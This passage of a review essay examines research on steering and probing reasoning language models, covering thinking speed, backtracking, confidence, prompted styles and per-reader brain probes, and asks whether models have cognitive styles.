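Lin and colleagues also varied the strength from token to token. They slowed the model down wherever its early and late layers predicted very different next words, which they took as a sign of difficulty. On average, accuracy rose by 1.3 points while the number of tokens fell by 8.6%.

As a control, the researchers let a coin flip choose between the fastest and slowest settings at each token in the 7-billion-parameter model. This was less accurate than the adaptive method and made responses 13% to 17% longer than without steering, even though the two settings push equally hard in opposite directions. Some of the lengthening may therefore come from disturbing the hidden states in any direction. The coin flips test only the timing of the steering, so a comparison with random vectors of the same size would help test whether its direction matters.

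The researchers compare fast and slow chains to System 1 and System 2, psychologists' names for intuitive and deliberate thinking. The comparison is loose, because the model does about the same amount of computation per token in both cases, so a "fast" chain is just a short one. It also isn't obviously more intuitive. In the fast chain they give as an example, the model searches for two numbers that multiply to 90 and add up to −47, a textbook procedure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) mentions a similar objection to the psychological theory from Keren and Schul, who pointed out that speed, effort and consciousness don't always occur together in experiments, so a person can think both quickly and deliberately.

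### Backtracking and expressed uncertainty

Slow chains differ from fast ones in several ways, such as how often the model expresses doubt or changes its approach. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for a separate vector for each behaviour. They gave three models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, 500 tasks ranging from formal logic to creative problem solving. All three models were distilled, meaning that their developers had trained them on the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

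GPT-4o split each chain into passages and labelled them with behaviours such as recalling a fact, testing an example, expressing uncertainty or backtracking (dropping the current approach for another). To get a vector for each behaviour, the researchers averaged the hidden states over its passages, including the token just before each passage, and subtracted the average over all the data. They chose the layer where they estimated that adding the vector would change the next-token predictions most, skipping early layers in which the vectors mostly reflected individual words.

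On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector generally made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. In one example, the model had to find the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. When the researchers steered it towards recalling facts, it began by listing the four suits and the number of cards in each.

The tasks were the same with and without steering, so their demands can't explain the change, but steering may have changed only the model's wording. GPT-4o labelled "Hmm, let's see" as an expression of uncertainty, so a vector that only made such phrases more frequent would look successful. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking also have a moderate positive cosine similarity, but Venhoff and colleagues still regard the two as different mechanisms. One way to check would be to measure how much each vector changes the other behaviour.

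Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, provide evidence that backtracking vectors do more than insert words. They took hidden states from the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, 8 to 13 tokens before it backtracked, usually near the start of the previous sentence. The vector did not directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but" in the model's final step, yet steering with it made "wait" and "hmm" much more frequent. Its effect was far larger than that of vectors for deduction or for setting up the problem. Random noise also raised the frequency somewhat, which fits the longer responses in the coin-flip experiment.

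Ward and colleagues could compute the vector equally well from the base model, the version before reasoning training. The vector made the reasoning model backtrack but not the base model, so training seems to have connected an existing direction to a new behaviour. However, the direction was a poor probe, because it was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack and sometimes inactive where it did. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for steering usually isn't the best one for detection, and this is an extreme case.

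### Confidence or style?

A vector can also change backtracking indirectly. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models at the points where they proposed an answer. In 84% to 89% of the reasoning chains, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer five to nine times on average before stopping.

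After these proposals, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They used the difference between the average hidden states for high and low ratings as a confidence direction. Steering along it changed the probability of a backtracking word about as much as steering along a direction fitted to backtracking itself, but the backtracking direction had little effect on the confidence ratings. Steering towards confidence from the middle of a chain shortened the remaining text by 1,323 tokens on average, and steering away from it added 2,511.

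Cheng and colleagues also compared steering with editing the text. Adding a confident sentence after a proposed answer made the model stop reasoning soon afterwards more often than steering did. But steering at a single token was much better at preventing a backtracking word from coming next. Both the words already written and the hidden state at the decision point therefore seem to influence whether the model continues.

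The amount of confidence someone needs before stopping could be a cognitive style, though confidence itself isn't. Two people may be equally unsure of an answer, and one hands it in while the other checks it again. If a model backtracks less after steering, it may have become more confident or it may need less confidence to stop, and we can't tell which by counting how often it writes "Wait".

The models may also differ in how closely stopping depends on confidence. Projections onto the confidence direction correlated with stopping at 0.49 and 0.64 in two models, but not at all in the third, which was distilled. Cheng and colleagues warn that steering along a direction can work even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to the same extent.

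### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate the ability to use a reasoning behaviour from the tendency to use it. They identified the behaviours without human labels, using small sparse autoencoders trained on the average hidden state of each sentence. They then built hybrids of a base model and a reasoning model, in which the base model wrote the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, they used its hidden state to select one of 5 to 15 behaviours and steered the base model with the matching vector.

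This affected only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. With four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap in maths accuracy between the base and reasoning models. With four distilled models, they recovered 11%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

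Changing when a model uses its abilities is close to what psychologists mean by a change of style. But a style should be neutral, and this change also made the models much better at maths. A handful of vectors can't store the solutions to thousands of problems, but the hybrid still depends on the reasoning model to decide where to intervene, and those decisions may contain some of the reasoning model's mathematical ability.

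### Five prompted styles in a small model

The aim of an informal experiment posted online in 2026 was to find styles of thinking that are hard to recognise in the text. Instructions in the system prompt told Llama 3.2 3B to discuss simple topics, such as how to ride a bike, in one of five styles: linear, by analogy, Socratic (through questions), by contrast or dialectical (by weighing opposing views). In an earlier round with different styles, a stronger language model had identified the style from the text 91% of the time, often from its formatting, so every style now had to be written in flowing prose.

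For each text, the author calculated roughly 1,800 features of the model's run, covering next-token probabilities, attention patterns, changes in the data that attention stores about earlier tokens, and hidden states reduced by PCA. A classifier made of many decision trees used these features to identify the style of about 70% of texts on topics it had not seen in training, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

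A commenter objected that this seemed to be just writing several kinds of prompt and training a classifier to tell them apart, which couldn't isolate anything separate from meaning. The author replied that the test topics were new, that a prompt-swap test showed the classifier wasn't just detecting the prompt, and that text-based methods did worse.

Testing on new topics rules out memorised subject matter, but each style had the same instruction in training and testing, so the features might only have registered the system prompt. In the prompt-swap test, the system prompt asked for a Socratic text, the user's message asked for a linear one, and the model wrote linear prose. A classifier could not tell these runs from ordinary linear ones (50% accuracy, the same as guessing), which is evidence against that explanation. But the model had followed the user's instruction to write linearly, so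 the features could still reflect the latest instruction or the wording of the output.

The evidence that internal features outperform text-based methods is weaker than the reply suggests. The author cited 65% for the internal features, 45% for word counts and 28% for the stronger language model, but only for the Socratic style. Over all five styles, a classifier using word counts came within two points of the internal features. For texts in the contrast style, the word-count classifier reached 95% and the internal features 60%, because phrases such as "in contrast" identified the style.

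The experiment also had only 18 Socratic texts, so the difference between 65% and 45% is about four texts. If the other styles had as many, the total was 90, and an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of more than nine percentage points. The experiment can't show that either method is better overall.

The author later trained a small neural network to distinguish the styles using each type of input. It scored 78% with the internal features, 48% with text embeddings and 14% with word counts. The network had overfitted the word counts, scoring 86 points higher on the training data. An ordinary classifier had already reached about 68% with the same counts, so they did contain information about style.

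Adding the text embeddings to the internal features corrected the results for five texts and made four others wrong. The author took this as further evidence that the two measure different things. But if both contained independent information about style, we would expect them to do better together.

The network also separated the styles, which linear projections failed to do. The author measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The score was negative for the linear projections and 0.18 for the network. The author concluded that the styles lie on a curved surface, but a linear projection could also fail through overfitting, since there were about 20 times as many features as texts. Most of the features also weren't hidden states, so the result is little evidence about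 whether style has a linear direction in the residual stream.

The author calls the samples small and wants to repeat the work on larger models. Feeding the finished texts back after a neutral prompt could also help rule out the instruction as the cause.

### A space of abilities built from text

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *UniCog*, study cognitive abilities rather than styles. They use maths problems rewritten in nine ways, for example by removing a condition, adding an irrelevant one, or making the solver work backwards. They treat each version as requiring its own ability, which they acknowledge is a simplification, and analyse eight of the nine in six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2.

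Liu and colleagues compare the models in a "latent mind space". To build it, they trained two networks, both based on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, on about 860,000 worked maths solutions. One network turns a sentence into 14,336 numbers, at most 512 of which aren't zero, and the other tries to reconstruct the sentence from them. They then passed the six models' written solutions through the first network, so the numbers describe what the models wrote, not their hidden states.

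They argue that the small network can stand in for the larger models because it reproduces their output well. But two networks can produce the same text from very different hidden states, and the match isn't especially close. The KL divergence between the small network's predictions and those of Qwen3-8B was about 1.6. In natural logarithms, this means that one network typically gives a word about a fifth of the probability the other does.

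Any two versions of the problems shared 82% to 97% of their active numbers, against 3.6% expected at random and 53% for general text. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a shared core of reasoning. But the versions come from the same maths problems, so their solutions also share topics, vocabulary and format. The remaining numbers identified the version with a precision of 0.72, but wording could explain this too, since a solution to a problem with a missing condition may include a remark that something is missing.

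The most useful finding is that the active numbers were 1.1 to 2 times larger in wrong solutions, and this difference remained after controlling for length. The researchers used it to weight several candidate answers to the same question, which raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 46.0% to 53.5%. A simple majority vote reached 49.2%, so the weighting added about four points for GPT-4o and between one and two for the other three models tested. The method is a promising way to detect errors from text, but it can't show how GPT-4o processes a problem internally.

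### Probes fitted to individual readers

A probe can also reveal differences between people. In *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026) used eye-tracking and EEG recordings (brain activity measured from the scalp) of 30 people reading sentences. They ran the same sentences through Qwen2.5-7B and reduced each word's hidden state to 50 numbers. For each reader, they fitted a linear regression to predict from these numbers how strongly the brain responded to each word.

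For fast brain waves known as high gamma, the predictions from individual regressions had an average rank correlation of 0.183 with the recordings, compared with 0.020 for a single regression fitted to everyone. Randomly pairing words with recordings brought both correlations close to zero. Individual regressions on static word vectors reached 0.057. For the number of times a reader looked at a word, which depends mainly on the word, individual regressions did almost no better than the shared one (0.234 against 0.231).

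The regressions also worked less well on people other than the reader whose data had trained them. For pupil size, the correlation was 0.369 for that reader and 0.143 for the others. The 0.369 probably includes training data, because individual regressions reached only 0.261 on held-out sentences, but even 0.261 is well above 0.143.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that language models encode structure specific to individual people. But the model received only the sentences, so its hidden states were the same for all 30 readers. Suppose one entry of the hidden state represents how rare a word is and another how emotional it is. If one reader's brain responds to rare words and another's to emotional ones, their regressions will have the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The difference between the readers is entirely in these weights, which come from the recordings, while the model provides only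 a detailed description of the words.

These differences also may not be cognitive styles. The individual advantage was largest for pupil size, which depends partly on age and alertness. Showing that they are styles would require testing whether the readers' weights predict how they approach other tasks. Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also study thinking style as a human property. Their benchmark, in *Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding*, tests whether models can recognise it in people.

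### What it could mean for a model to have a cognitive style

The prompted-style experiment is mainly about a model's ability to write in a Socratic or a linear way on request. A cognitive style would instead be the approach the model tends to take when nobody has asked for a particular one and several would work.

A style of thinking would also have to be more stable than a passing state. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes for states such as effort and intended audience. The probes' accuracy rises from 0.63 in a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 1.00 in the largest models of the same family. Such states could change with every prompt, so even a perfect reading of them wouldn't reveal a lasting preference.

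There is some behavioural evidence of lasting preferences. Venhoff and colleagues tested distilled reasoning models and ordinary models on 100 varied tasks. The reasoning models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and a larger share of their sentences backtracked or expressed uncertainty. But the two groups also differ in ability, so these differences can't be attributed to style alone.

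The steering experiments show that a single direction can change a tendency across subjects. Lin and colleagues found their thinking-speed direction using only maths problems, but steering along it also changed the length of answers about science and programming. The confidence directions from five datasets had cosine similarities of at least 0.85 within each model. We would expect such generality if models had an internal setting for style. However, these experiments don't show whether models differ along that direction without steering.

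A direct test could compare several versions of one model that solve the same problems equally reliably. Researchers would rank the versions by how confident each is when it stops checking its answers in maths, then see whether the ranking holds in law and programming, and with differently worded prompts. If it did, the versions would differ in a stable preference and not just in ability. Researchers could then steer the least cautious version, which stops checking at the lowest confidence, and see whether it behaves like the most cautious one in all three subjects without becoming less confident in its answers.
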